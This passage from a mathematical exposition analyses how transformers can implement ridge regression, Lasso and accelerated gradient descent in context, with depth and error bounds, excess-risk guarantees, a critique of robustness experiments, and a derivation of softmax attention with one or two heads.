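The last entries of the query and key vectors keep the query column out of this sum. They lower its score by 2R, where R is at least as large as any ⟨w, x_q⟩ that can occur. The score is then always negative, and ReLU removes it. (Some formulas in the paper's appendix have the indicator the wrong way round here, but its matrices are correct.)

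The third head gives every column a score of 1, so it averages N + 1 identical copies of the shrinkage term −ηλw. Least squares has no shrinkage term, so it doesn't need this head.

In the previous section's example, the prompt holds (1, 2) and (2, 4), with η = 0.2 and λ = 0, and the first layer produces w = 1. In the second layer the residuals are −1 and −2, so head 1 has scores of zero and head 2 has scores of 1/2 and 1. Together the heads add 0.5 to w. Each further layer halves the remaining distance to the correct value of 2. After ten layers w is 1.998, and the prediction for x_q = 3 is 5.994, compared with 3 after one layer. The same weights converge on any one-dimensional prompt whose sample covariance is between 0 and 10.

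One more layer then makes the prediction. It has two heads, whose values go into the label row:

| Head | Query vector Qhᵢ | Key vector Khⱼ | Value Vhⱼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | xᵢ | w | 1 |
| 2 | xᵢ | −w | −1 |

The two heads add ReLU(⟨w, x_q⟩) − ReLU(−⟨w, x_q⟩) = ⟨w, x_q⟩ to the zero in the query column's label slot. All earlier layers have identical weights, so the construction is a looped transformer with one extra layer at the end.

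### How many layers it takes

Theorem 4 of Bai and colleagues states how large this transformer has to be. It uses the following quantities:

- B_x bounds the length of every input, including the query, and B_y bounds the size of every label.
- α and β are lower and upper bounds on the eigenvalues of the sample covariance XᵀX/N.
- B_w/2 bounds the length of the ridge solution.
- κ = (β + λ)/(α + λ) is the largest condition number that these bounds allow.
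- R = max(B_xB_w, B_y, 1).
- ε is the permitted error in the prediction and must be less than B_xB_w/2.

For any λ ≥ 0 and any choice of these bounds with α + λ > 0, there is a transformer without MLPs that has

L = ⌈2κ log(B_xB_w/(2ε))⌉ + 1

layers, at most three heads per layer, and a parameter norm of at most 4R + 8/(β + λ). On every prompt within the bounds, its prediction differs from that of ridge regression by at most ε. The weight vector in each column of the second-to-last layer is also within ε/B_x of the ridge solution. The logarithm is natural, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

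The proof sets η = 1/(β + λ). By a standard theorem on strongly convex functions, each gradient step then divides the distance to the solution by at least e^(1/(2κ)). This distance is at most B_w/2 at the start and must fall to ε/B_x, which takes 2κ log(B_xB_w/(2ε)) steps. The heads compute every step exactly, so the only error comes from stopping after finitely many steps. The bound on the ridge solution is B_w/2 rather than B_w because the estimate can overshoot the solution. The estimate never moves farther from the solution, so its length stays below B_w, as the masking of the query requires.

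The norm bound is the sum of the contributions from one layer's matrices. The key and query matrices contribute at most 2 + R, the value matrices of the first two heads at most 8η, and that of the third ηλ. Only the masking entry makes the norm depend on R. Extra layers do not increase the bound, because the norm is a maximum over layers.

If κ = 10, B_xB_w = 10 and ε = 0.01, the logarithm is log 500 ≈ 6.21 and the construction has 126 layers. If the labels are at most 10 and β + λ = 1, the norm bound is 48.

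This number of layers is higher than necessary. For a quadratic loss such as ridge, each step with η = 1/(β + λ) multiplies the distance by at most 1 − 1/κ. In this example, 59 steps are enough, which makes 60 layers in total. The longer step η = 2/(α + β + 2λ) improves the factor to (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) and reduces the total to 32 layers. With either step size, the number of layers is still proportional to κ when κ is large.

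The depth is "logarithmically many layers", as Bai and colleagues describe it, only if κ is fixed. In the example, reducing ε by a factor of ten adds about 46 layers, whereas raising κ from 10 to 100 increases the total from 126 to 1,244. κ can grow in proportion to N if the penalty shrinks as the prompt grows and the inputs hardly vary in some direction. For least squares with fewer examples than dimensions, α and λ are both zero, so κ is infinite and the theorem gives no bound.

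The Gaussian inputs in the running example have no maximum length, but inputs longer than 8 and ridge solutions longer than 2 are very rare. With B_x = 8, B_w = 4 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 160 layers for 40 examples, where κ is about 14 with the ridge penalty. For 400 examples, κ is about 2.5 and 30 layers are enough. The model that Garg and colleagues trained on noiseless data in the same dimension had only 12 layers. The comparison is loose because the theorem covers the worst prompt within the bounds, while a trained model only has to do well on average. Still, the gap is a reason to doubt that trained models take one plain gradient step per layer.

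The construction can handle a new covariance with the same weights, as long as the eigenvalues stay between α and β. Outside this range it can do much worse than a single layer. Suppose we build it for 400 examples, with β = 1.5, and then scale the inputs by three. The largest eigenvalue rises to about 13.5, and each step multiplies the error in that direction by about −8. After 29 steps the error has grown by a factor of more than 10²⁵, whereas a single layer trained on long prompts would predict nine times the correct value. A larger β prevents this, but covering both the original and the scaled inputs takes roughly ten times as many layers.

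### How errors build up over the layers

For the squared loss, the heads compute the gradient step exactly. Other losses need approximations, and an error in one layer affects all later layers. Theorem 13 of Bai and colleagues covers any loss ℓ(⟨w, x⟩, y) that is convex in its first argument, provided a weighted sum of ReLUs can approximate its derivative in that argument. If each layer makes an error of at most δ in w, after L layers w is at most Lδ away from the result of exact gradient descent.

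The reason, given in their Lemma 14, is that a gradient step on a convex function never moves two points further apart. Let F be the function, w and w′ two points, and g and g′ the gradients there (just for this argument). After a step of size η, their squared distance is

‖w − w′‖² − 2η⟨w − w′, g − g′⟩ + η²‖g − g′‖².

If the curvature of F is at most S in every direction, convexity implies that ⟨w − w′, g − g′⟩ is at least ‖g − g′‖²/S. The last two terms therefore sum to at most zero whenever η ≤ 2/S. Let w be the transformer's estimate and w′ the exact one. The step does not increase the distance between them, and the layer's own error adds at most δ. The bound holds as long as Lδ is at most B_w/2, because the approximation of the derivative is valid only while w has length at most B_w.

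If the curvature is also bounded below, as with a ridge penalty, the total error stays bounded instead of growing linearly with the number of steps. With η equal to one over the largest curvature, each step multiplies the existing error by at most 1 − 1/κ and adds at most δ, so the total never exceeds κδ.

Without convexity, the errors can grow exponentially. In a direction where the loss has curvature −m, a gradient step multiplies distances by 1 + ηm. If ηm = 0.1, errors of size δ in each of 125 layers can add up to about 1.5 million δ, compared with at most 125δ in the convex case.

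### Other losses and the number of heads

Each ReLU takes one head. Two heads are enough for the squared loss because its derivative, ⟨w, x⟩ − y, is exactly a combination of two ReLUs. The derivative of the logistic loss, the standard loss for labels that are 0 or 1, contains the smooth function 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which no finite number of ReLUs can reproduce exactly.

For general smooth losses, Bai and colleagues use about 1/ε² heads per layer, up to logarithmic factors, where ε is now the error in the derivative. They first write the derivative as a weighted average of infinitely many ReLUs. An average of M ReLUs drawn at random from these has an error of order 1/√M, so reaching error ε requires about 1/ε² ReLUs. Since a random draw achieves this error with positive probability, some fixed choice of ReLUs must achieve it too. The parameter norm stays bounded as M grows because each head's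 value matrix is proportional to 1/M.

This makes the layers very large. For logistic regression with the statistically optimal error rate, the bound on the number of heads per layer is of order d³N, which is 3.2 million for d = 20 and N = 400, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

However, this is an upper bound from a general argument, and far fewer heads are enough for logistic regression. The only nonlinear part of its derivative is a function of the single number ⟨w, x⟩, which straight segments can approximate. The approximation error falls with the square of the number of segments, so the number of heads grows only as 1/√ε. If |⟨w, x⟩| is at most 10, about 25 heads achieve an error of 0.01, compared with a 1/ε² of 10,000.

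Softmax attention can avoid the approximation for a related loss. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that softmax layers exactly reproduce normalised gradient descent on the exponential loss, which for labels of ±1 is the average of exp(−yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩). Dividing the gradient of this loss by the loss gives a weighted average of the vectors −yᵢxᵢ, where the weights are the softmax of the values −yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩.

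For the Lasso, the construction uses an MLP instead of a third head. The Lasso penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w instead of its squared length, which favours solutions with many zeros. After each gradient step on the squared loss, an algorithm for the Lasso moves every entry of w towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero if it would cross over. This function is piecewise linear, so an MLP can compute it exactly, and the attention layer keeps its two gradient heads. To bring the Lasso loss within ε of its minimum, Bai and colleagues use ⌈βB_w²/ε⌉ + 1 layers. The depth grows linearly with 1/ε, rather than logarithmically as it does for ridge, because this result doesn't assume a lower bound on the curvature.

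### Accelerated gradient descent

Plain gradient descent uses only the current estimate. Nesterov's accelerated version also uses the previous one to extrapolate before it computes the next gradient, and the number of steps then grows with √κ instead of κ. Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, build a transformer that runs this algorithm on the ridge loss. One step consists of two updates:

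- w_new = v − η · (gradient at v)
- v_new = w_new + ((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1)) (w_new − w_old)

Each column now stores v and the previous estimate as well as w, which takes 2d more rows. Three heads compute the gradient at v as before. An attention layer can only add to what is in a row, and the rows to be updated hold w rather than v, so a fourth head adds v − w. The MLP then computes v_new and saves w_new as the previous estimate for the next layer. Both operations are linear, so pairs of ReLUs compute them exactly, using 4d hidden units together.

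The parameter norm is at most 10 + (λ + 2)/(B_x² + λ). This bound does not depend on R, because each example's input and label share one column, the prediction is made in a separate column, and the keys of the gradient heads are zero in the prediction columns.

With B_xB_w = 10 and ε = 0.01, the two formulas give the following depths, including one layer for the prediction:

| κ | Plain gradient descent (Bai and colleagues) | Accelerated (Lin and colleagues) |
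|---|---|---|
| 10 | 126 | 56 |
| 100 | 1,244 | 218 |
| 1,000 | 12,431 | 831 |

The accelerated depth, 2√κ log((1 + κ)B_xB_w/(2ε)), grows slightly faster than √κ because κ also appears inside the logarithm. Lemma 14 doesn't apply to accelerated gradient descent, since an accelerated step is not a plain gradient step from the previous estimate. The lemma isn't needed for the ridge loss, because the layers compute every step exactly.

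### Predicting at every position

In the construction of Bai and colleagues, every column can attend to every other column. Language models are usually causal decoders, in which a column can attend only to itself and earlier columns. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2023) adapts the three-head construction to this setting, with inputs and labels in separate columns, so that it performs ridge regression at every input using the examples before it.

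The first layer copies each input into the column of its label, so that one column contains a complete example. A single head can do this if every column stores its position k along with k² and k³. The head gives an earlier column ℓ the score k[1 − (k − ℓ − 1)²], which is k when ℓ = k − 1 and zero or negative otherwise. ReLU sets the other scores to zero, and dividing by k, the number of columns available, leaves a weight of exactly 1. The parameter norm does not count the prompt's entries, which can be large. With 40 examples, which fill 80 columns, k³ reaches 512,000. Bai and colleagues describe a similar conversion with two layers and three heads in each.

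Each input column now has its own weight estimate w, fitted to the examples before it, whereas all columns share one w in the original construction. The layers therefore run N gradient descents in parallel. The shrinkage head can no longer average over all columns and must instead select the current column, again using the position entries. The prediction layer does the same. The gradient heads also have to exclude the current input, which has no label yet, so they use offsets that depend on position. For the required quantity z, one head computes ReLU(z + offset) and the other subtracts ReLU(offset). The difference is z when the offset is large and positive, as it is for earlier examples, and zero when the offset is large and negative.

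The effective step size also varies. At the i-th input there are i − 1 earlier examples but 2i − 1 columns to divide by, so the step is η(i − 1)/(2i − 1), which rises from η/3 at the second input towards η/2. Guo and colleagues choose η so that even the longest step is safe, and the shorter ones slow down convergence. The construction needs

⌈3κ log(B_xB_w/(2ε))⌉ + 2

layers, three heads and a width of at least 2d + 10. In the example with κ = 10, this makes 189 layers instead of 126.

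κ itself increases the required depth much more. The first few inputs have fewer than d examples before them, so the smallest eigenvalue of their sample covariance is zero and only the penalty keeps κ finite. Guo and colleagues therefore use κ = 1 + B_x²/λ. In the running example with λ = 0.125 and B_x = 8, κ rises from about 14 to 513, and the formula gives almost 8,900 layers instead of about 160.

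Guo and colleagues also looked for parts of this design in trained 12-layer models, using labels that were linear in a fixed nonlinear function of the inputs. They fitted linear probes, which are linear models trained to recover a given quantity from a layer's output, and found that the lower layers computed this function and copied the result into the next column. When they detached the upper layers and fed them new linear problems through a trainable embedding, these layers came close to the optimal error. These results support the copying step and the division of labour between layers, but they don't show which regression algorithm the upper layers use.

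A transformer built by the constructions of Bai and colleagues or Guo and colleagues uses the same λ for prompts of every length, but the Bayes penalty dσ²/N falls as the prompt grows. In the running example, the Bayes penalty for 40 examples is λ = 0.125. Ridge regression with that penalty has an excess risk of about 0.024 on 400 examples, compared with 0.013 with the Bayes penalty for 400.

The causal decoder of Lin and colleagues does not have this problem. Only the current column contributes to its shrinkage head, and the layer divides that contribution by the number of columns, so the penalty falls as 1/N. If their λ is set to dσ², which is 5 in the running example, the estimate converges to the Bayes predictor at every prompt length. Their bound on κ, 2N(B_x² + λ)/λ, grows with N, so the depth grows roughly as √N. The bound is this large because their inputs are actions that an algorithm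 selects to earn rewards, and these actions may not vary in every direction.

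## Excess risk of the gradient-descent construction

Theorem 4 of Bai and colleagues bounds the distance between the transformer's prediction and that of ridge regression or least squares on the same prompt. A bound on the excess risk must also include the error of least squares, which comes from the limited number of noisy examples. The transformer can't reduce that error, so it only needs enough layers to make its distance from the least-squares prediction small in comparison.

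### Approximation error and statistical error

Let ŵ be the transformer's final weight vector, ŵ_LS the least-squares solution and w* the best linear predictor. For any vector v, write ‖v‖_Σ = √(vᵀΣv), which is the root-mean-square size of ⟨v, x⟩ over new inputs. The excess risk of ŵ is the square of ‖ŵ − w*‖_Σ, and the triangle inequality splits this distance in two:

‖ŵ − w*‖_Σ ≤ ‖ŵ − ŵ_LS‖_Σ + ‖ŵ_LS − w*‖_Σ.

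If the network's prediction is within ε of least squares on every input, the approximation error ‖ŵ − ŵ_LS‖_Σ is at most ε. The average square of the statistical error ‖ŵ_LS − w*‖_Σ is the excess risk of least squares, which is of order dσ²/N. Setting ε = √(dσ²/N) gives both errors the same order, and the total excess risk is at most about 4dσ²/N when N is much larger than d.

With 400 examples in the running example, this ε is 0.112. Under the previous section's bounds (κ = 2.5 and B_xB_w = 32), reaching this accuracy takes 26 layers, and the excess risk is at most 0.051, compared with 0.013 for least squares. Twelve more layers divide ε by ten and lower the excess risk bound to 0.016. These figures leave out the rare prompts that exceed the previous section's bounds.

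Longer prompts need more layers, because the statistical error of least squares shrinks and the network's approximation error must shrink too. Doubling N divides ε by √2, which adds about 0.7κ layers, or fewer than two here. Less noise also increases the number of layers needed. Without noise, least squares has no statistical error once N ≥ d, so the approximation error cannot fall below it at any finite depth.

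### The guarantee and its assumptions

Corollary 5 of Bai and colleagues extends this argument to every task distribution that satisfies five conditions, which they call Assumption A:

- Inputs are never longer than B_x, and labels never exceed B_y in size.
- The eigenvalues of the covariance Σ lie between λ_min > 0 and λ_max, and κ = λ_max/λ_min.
- After rescaling to identity covariance, the inputs are sub-Gaussian with parameter K, meaning that their tails in every direction are no heavier than those of a Gaussian whose spread is proportional to K.
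- The best linear predictor w* has length at most B_w*.
- At every input x, the average of (y − ⟨w*, x⟩)² over the possible labels is at most σ².

The result also assumes that B_x is of order √d, σ is at most a constant, and B_y, B_w*, λ_max and K are constants. If N is at least of order d, up to logarithmic factors, a transformer with O(κ log(κN/σ)) layers has an excess risk of order dσ²/N, also up to logarithmic factors. The same weights achieve this on all such distributions. The network is the gradient-descent construction with λ = 0, so two heads per layer are enough, and its parameter norm is of order √(κd).

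None of the five conditions requires the task to be linear. Let z = y − ⟨w*, x⟩ be the part of the label that the best linear predictor misses. In a linear task z is pure noise, but in general it also contains the misfit between a curved function and a straight line. By the definition of w*, the average of zx is zero, and the proof needs nothing more. The earlier formula for the error of least squares holds with z in place of the noise:

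ŵ_LS − w* = Σ̂⁻¹ · (1/N) Σᵢ zᵢxᵢ,

where the vectors zᵢxᵢ are independent with mean zero, so the squared length of their average falls as 1/N. The last condition limits the size of z, and together they give an excess risk of at most 4dσ²/N as long as Σ̂ is no smaller than half of Σ in any direction.

For example, let x be a single number, uniform between −1 and 1, and let y = x³ without noise. The best linear predictor is w* = 0.6, with a mean squared error of 0.023. Its squared error reaches a maximum of 0.16 at x = ±1, so σ² = 0.16 even though the labels contain no noise. With enough examples and layers, the network's error approaches 0.023 rather than zero, because on ordinary prompts its output is linear in the query.

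### Badly conditioned samples and clipping

Corollary 5 uses the condition number of the true covariance, but gradient descent works with the sample covariance. The proof therefore separates ordinary prompts from badly conditioned ones. On an ordinary prompt, the sample covariance lies between half and twice the true covariance in every direction, so its condition number is at most 4κ, and the norm of ŵ_LS is not unusually large. If N is at least a constant times K⁴(d + log(1/δ)), all but a fraction δ/10 of prompts are ordinary.

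On the remaining prompts, gradient descent with a fixed step size can diverge, and a few enormous predictions could dominate the average error. Bai and colleagues prevent this by clipping the output to the range from −B_y to B_y. Since the true label lies in this range, clipping never increases the error on any prompt, and it limits the squared error to 4B_y². The remaining prompts then add at most an amount of order B_y²δ to the risk. Choosing δ = dσ²/(B_y²N) makes this amount of order dσ²/N too, and such a small δ is feasible because N only has to grow with log(1/δ). An MLP with two hidden units can do the clipping by computing t − max(t − B_y, 0) + max(−t − B_y, 0).

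The last step of the published proof mistakenly applies the inequality (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b² to the whole risk, which would also double the error of the best linear predictor. Splitting the excess risk instead, as above, gives the stated result.

The constant in "at least of order d" is sizeable. For Gaussian inputs, the Marchenko–Pastur range implies that the smallest eigenvalue of the sample covariance is above one half only when N exceeds about 12d, or 233 examples in 20 dimensions. The running example meets this condition with 400 examples but not with 40, so the argument for Corollary 5 doesn't apply with 40.

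### Ridge regression when examples are scarce

When examples are scarce, a useful guarantee needs some knowledge of w*. Corollary 6 takes it from the prior of the running example (for any d and σ), under which the Bayes predictor is ridge regression with λ = dσ²/N. For this predictor the split into two errors is exact:

average squared error of the network = average squared error of the Bayes predictor + average squared gap between their predictions.

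There is no cross term because the Bayes predictor's error is uncorrelated with any function of the prompt. A network that stays within 0.05 of the ridge prediction therefore adds at most 0.0025 to the risk. With 40 examples, the previous section's formula gives about 160 layers for this accuracy, and the excess risk is at most 0.178 instead of 0.175 (again excluding rare prompts).

According to Corollary 6, a transformer with O(log(1/ε)) layers has an error within ε of the Bayes risk, with both measured as half the squared error. The result requires the number of examples N to be at least d/10, where d is the dimension, and at least of order log(1/ε), so the prompt can have fewer examples than dimensions.

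The penalty matters most when N is below or close to d. With fewer examples than dimensions, the data contain no information about some directions, and least squares fits the noise in the others exactly. As N approaches d, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the sample covariance approaches zero, so inverting the covariance greatly magnifies the noise.

| Running example | Shortest least-squares fit | Ridge with λ = dσ²/N (limiting formula) | κ with the penalty |
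|---|---|---|---|
| N = 10 | 0.778 | 0.640 | 13 |
| N = 18 | 4.60 | 0.431 | 16 |
| N = 20 | infinite | 0.390 | 17 |
| N = 40 | 0.263 | 0.175 | 14 |

With 18 examples, least squares has more than four times the excess risk of always predicting zero, while ridge regression has less than half.

The penalty also keeps κ, and with it the depth, finite when there are fewer examples than dimensions. The Marchenko–Pastur range gives

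κ ≈ 1 + (1 + √(N/d))²/σ² for N ≤ d.

In the running example, this quantity stays between 5 and 17. If the noise standard deviation σ fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the quantity would lie between 101 and 401. This dependence on σ does not appear in O(log(1/ε)) because σ is fixed in the proof, where κ = O(1 + σ⁻²).

In low dimensions, the requirement that N be of order log(1/ε) is stricter than N ≥ d/10. The proof needs N ≥ 8 log(12/δ), where δ bounds the probability of an unusual prompt, and even δ = 0.01 requires 57 examples. At that δ, N ≥ d/10 is the stricter condition only when d is above about 570. Ridge regression works well on much shorter prompts, but this proof doesn't cover them.

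### Choosing λ when the noise level is unknown

The Bayes penalty depends on the noise variance, which a real prompt doesn't reveal directly. Suppose that d = N = 20 and the standard deviation of the noise is either 0.1 or 0.5. The best penalties are then 0.01 and 0.25. The limiting theory for ridge regression gives the following excess risks:

| Penalty | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.01 | 0.095 | 1.18 |
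| λ = 0.05 | 0.129 | 0.556 |
| λ = 0.25 | 0.249 | 0.390 |

A penalty that suits one noise level can triple the excess risk at the other, and a compromise penalty raises it by about 40 per cent at both.

Bai and colleagues build a transformer that chooses the penalty for each prompt, much as a statistician would. It uses the following steps:

1. The indicator row divides the examples into a training part (1) and a validation part (−1), with 0 for the query.
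2. Separate groups of heads run K ridge regressions on the training part at the same time, each with its own penalty. Every column stores all K weight vectors, so the hidden width grows to order dK.
3. Each column computes the K predictions for its own input.
4. Three more layers average the squared errors over the validation examples and combine the predictions of the fits with the lowest validation errors.

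The network mixes the best fits because it can't simply pick one. Its output is a continuous function of the prompt, whereas a strict choice would jump whenever two validation errors cross. It therefore gives weight only to fits whose validation error is within a tolerance γ of the lowest. Mixing is safe because the squared loss is convex, so the mixture is never worse than the worst fit in it. Its risk exceeds that of the best of the K fits by at most γ plus twice the largest gap between a validation error and the true risk. (Proposition 15 in the paper has this gap only once, but the argument needs it twice, for the best fit and for the chosen one.)

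By Theorem 16, this network has O(log(1/ε)) layers and O(K) heads if all K ridge problems are well conditioned. Its weight vector is within ε of a mixture of the near-best fits. Theorem 17 applies the method to tasks with K possible noise levels, using the penalties dσₖ²/N. For large enough N and d, a transformer with O(log N) layers and O(K) heads comes within O((log K/N)^(1/3)) of the Bayes risk. As before, the constants depend on the noise. In a version with explicit constants, the depth is of order log(N/σ_min)/σ_min², where σ_min is the lowest noise level.

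We can recover the exponent 1/3 by balancing two effects of the validation set's size. With v validation examples, the validation errors are off by about √(log K/v), and the ridge fits lose a fraction v/N of their data. These quantities are equal when v is about N^(2/3)(log K)^(1/3), and each is then (log K/N)^(1/3).

Halving this extra error requires eight times as many examples. For K = 2 and N = 400, the expression equals 0.12 ignoring constants, about nine times the excess risk of ridge regression in the running example. The result is more useful when d and N grow together, because the Bayes excess risk then levels off at a positive value while the extra error still goes to zero.

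The exact Bayes predictor for unknown noise is also a mixture of the K ridge fits, but its mixing weights depend on the data in a complicated way. The construction doesn't reproduce these weights, yet its risk is provably close to the Bayes risk, both at each noise level and on average.

Bai and colleagues also trained transformers on this problem, with d = 20 and noise levels of 0.1 and 0.5. A GPT-2-style model trained on both levels came close to the Bayes predictor at each level, for every prompt length up to 40. With 20 examples, it beat ridge regression with any fixed penalty. Models trained on a single noise level were nearly optimal at that level and clearly worse at the other. A 12-layer ReLU transformer, the kind used in the theory, gave similar results with 20 examples. The paper's text lists four noise levels for this transformer's training, but the plots show only 0.1 and 0.5.

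These results show that the model adapts to the noise, but not that it does so by holding out examples. If it set aside 5 of 20 examples for validation and fitted ridge regression to the rest, the excess risk at noise level 0.5 would rise from 0.39 to 0.50. The trained model's near-optimal error suggests that it uses all the examples, perhaps with weights closer to the exact Bayes weights.

### When least squares is the wrong target

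The rate dσ²/N is the best possible over all tasks that satisfy Assumption A, but other methods can do better on tasks with more structure. If only s of the d weights are non-zero, the Lasso achieves an excess risk of order σ²s log(d)/N. Bai and colleagues prove that a transformer can match this rate, with a depth of order (B_w*²/σ²)(1 + d/N) up to logarithms. With 3 non-zero weights out of 20 and 10 examples, their trained model beat least squares but matched the Lasso only at some penalties.

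*Transformers with Signatures* (2026) extends the guarantee to nonlinear functions of whole paths, such as time series. Its transformer computes each path's signature, a list of features that summarises the path, and then runs sparse regression on these features. The error bound is again a sum of terms for the signature approximation, the statistical error, rare prompts and the network's own error. If the signature represents the function exactly and the network is accurate enough, the bound still has the Lasso rate.

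Least squares can also fail because of the noise, since its error is proportional to the noise variance and the bound is useless if that variance is infinite. *Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty* (Cao, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tested how well trained transformers perform on such data. It used a GPT-2-style model the same size as Garg and colleagues' model and, in the main experiments, trained it for the same number of steps. Separate experiments changed the distribution of the task weights, the inputs or the noise. The baselines were least squares, ridge regression and least absolute deviations, which minimises the sum of the absolute residuals instead of their squares. The paper presents most results as curves and gives few exact error values.

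With noiseless labels and exponentially distributed task weights, which are always positive, the transformer beat every baseline up to about 30 examples. With Laplace-distributed weights, which are symmetric around zero, its advantage disappeared at about 25 examples. It had no advantage when the weights were spread evenly over a sphere.

The model could have learned the distribution of the weights in training, which is a simpler explanation than Cao and colleagues' suggestion that it infers the distribution from the prompt. Exponential weights with rate 1 have mean 1 and variance 1. For N < d and standard Gaussian inputs, the minimum-norm least-squares fit has an average squared error of 2(d − N), while a fit that starts from the mean vector instead of zero has an error of d − N. An MLP can store a fixed starting point like this for a single attention layer, so the error can be halved without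 inferring the distribution from the prompt.

The transformer performed about as well as least squares, and its performance changed little when the inputs were skewed (Gamma-distributed) or correlated from one example to the next. The Gamma result is consistent with Corollary 5, whose rate does not depend on Gaussian inputs, although its formal assumptions exclude unbounded ones. The corollary does not cover the correlated inputs because it requires independent examples. The paper concludes that transformers are much less sensitive to the geometry of the inputs than classical methods, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

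The study used five noise distributions: Bernoulli, exponential, Gamma, Poisson and Student-t. In the main experiments, the transformer matched or beat the baselines on all of them, with a clear lead for Gamma noise. But the first four distributions have a positive mean, and the baselines have no intercept (constant term) to absorb it. In the main Gamma experiment the noise has mean 2, so a fit without an intercept has an average absolute error of 2 even with the exact w*. Adding the best constant lowers the error to 1.05, and a transformer can learn this constant in training. The missing intercept would also explain why the transformer's lead grew with the shape parameter of the Gamma noise and the rate of the Poisson noise, since both raise the mean.

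A transformer can have negative excess risk in this case because the best linear predictor also lacks an intercept. A negative value doesn't mean that the transformer has a better way to estimate w*.

Exponential noise is never negative, so the maximum-likelihood fit must lie on or below every label. Cao and colleagues describe their baseline, least absolute deviations, as the maximum-likelihood method for this noise, but it lacks that constraint and its fit passes between the labels. A method can therefore beat this baseline without beating the optimal one.

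The Student-t results are more informative because this noise is symmetric around zero. With two degrees of freedom, the noise has infinite variance. The transformer improved with more examples and clearly outperformed least squares and ridge regression, which did not improve. With three degrees of freedom, the variance is finite, and the transformer no longer outperformed them.

Even here, the comparison with robust methods is uncertain, because at least one baseline seems to have had numerical problems. In theory, the squared error of least absolute deviations falls as about 2d/N for noise with two degrees of freedom and standard Gaussian inputs. The study ran this method with two solvers that should give the same fit, but only one of them improved with more examples.

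The paper is also inconsistent about the training loss: the caption for the noise experiments mentions absolute error, while the conclusion mentions squared error. If the model was trained on absolute error, it was already being trained to ignore outliers.

All the reported comparisons also train and test on the same kind of data. They show that a transformer can learn to handle non-Gaussian data it has trained on, but Corollary 5 covers a whole class of distributions with one set of weights, and trained models have not shown this generality. Hill and colleagues restricted the training tasks to weight vectors from a 10-dimensional subspace and found much the same failure outside it as with restricted inputs. Liu and colleagues changed the label distribution but kept the input spectrum the same, and a trained 12-layer transformer was far less robust than gradient descent. Naim also tested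 trained models on rescaled labels, in nonlinear regression. Rescaling is harmless for least squares, because its predictions double if all labels double. The gradient-descent construction scales the same way until it reaches its bounds on labels and weights.

The construction can also handle heavy-tailed noise if it uses a different loss. The Huber loss is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones, which limits the influence of outliers. Its derivative is the residual r clipped to the range from −c to c, or

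max(r + c, 0) − max(r − c, 0) − c.

This is a sum of two ReLUs and a constant, and a third ReLU can supply the constant. Three heads per layer, the same number as for ridge regression, therefore compute each gradient step exactly. Treating the constant row of the prompt as one more input adds an intercept.

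## Softmax attention with one head and with two

A gradient step gives an example's label negative weight when its input points away from the query. Linear and ReLU attention can both do this, but softmax weights are always positive, so a single softmax head can only take a weighted average of the labels. Two heads can subtract one average from another, and the difference can approximate a gradient step arbitrarily well.

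### One head averages the labels

Let Q and K copy out the inputs, scaled so that example i has the score γ⟨xᵢ, x_q⟩, and let V copy the label and multiply it by an output weight μ. If the query column is left out of the sum, the head predicts μf(γ), where

f(γ) = Σᵢ yᵢ exp(γ⟨xᵢ, x_q⟩) / Σₖ exp(γ⟨xₖ, x_q⟩).

The function f is a kernel smoother, which estimates the value at a point by averaging the labels of nearby examples. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) points out that when all inputs have the same length, the weight of example i is proportional to exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x_q‖²/2), which is a Gaussian kernel. Because f is an average of the labels, it can't leave their range. In the earlier example with (1, 2) and (2, 4), f(γ) lies between 2 and 4 for every γ, while the correct label at x_q = 3 is 6, so only μ can make up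 the difference.

For small γ, the approximation exp(s) ≈ 1 + s gives

f(γ) ≈ ȳ + γ · (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ⟨xᵢ − x̄, x_q⟩,

where ȳ is the average label and x̄ the average input. The sum is the prediction of a gradient step on centred inputs. To give this step the size η, μ has to be η/γ, but then the prediction also contains (η/γ)ȳ. With mean-zero inputs and noise, ȳ is only sampling error, but dividing it by a small γ makes it large enough to drown out the rest.

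### Two heads cancel the average label

Now add a second head with −γ in place of γ and −μ in place of μ. The layer predicts μ[f(γ) − f(−γ)]. The average label cancels, and so does every other term with an even power of γ. With μ = η/(2γ), the prediction approaches

(η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ⟨xᵢ − x̄, x_q⟩

as γ goes to zero. In the example above, a centred step of size η = 4 gives exactly 6:

| γ | Output weight μ | Prediction at x_q = 3 |
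|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.62 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 5.955 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 5.9996 |

Reducing γ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the error a hundred times smaller, because the largest remaining term is proportional to γ². He and colleagues prove a weaker bound for Gaussian data. If γ is small compared with 1/√d, then with high probability the two predictions differ by at most about γd√(1 + σ²), up to logarithmic factors.

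A better approximation requires a larger parameter norm. The two value matrices together contribute η/γ, so the norm is about 40 in the second row of the table and 400 in the third. A linear head takes a step of the same size with a norm of 1 + η, or 5. We also cannot move a constant factor from V to the scores, as in linear attention, because the exponential depends on the scores' absolute size. A very small γ also magnifies rounding errors, because the prediction becomes a small difference between two large numbers.

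Centring the inputs raises the excess risk very little. For Gaussian inputs, the calculation from the section on linear attention gives an excess risk of 26/(N + 25) in the running example, compared with 26/(N + 26) for an ordinary gradient step. The increase is the same as that from having one fewer example.

He et al. show that 2M softmax heads can approximate any M linear heads, as long as the columns of the prompt average to nearly zero. Multi-step constructions that use linear attention therefore also work with softmax attention and twice as many heads, provided the same condition holds in every layer.

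### Very long prompts need no second head

If the inputs are Gaussian and the prompt is long enough, one softmax head is also linear in the query, and γ need not be small. Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention*, give a short derivation. For standard Gaussian inputs, the softmax multiplies the density exp(−‖x‖²/2) by exp(γ⟨x, x_q⟩), and completing the square gives

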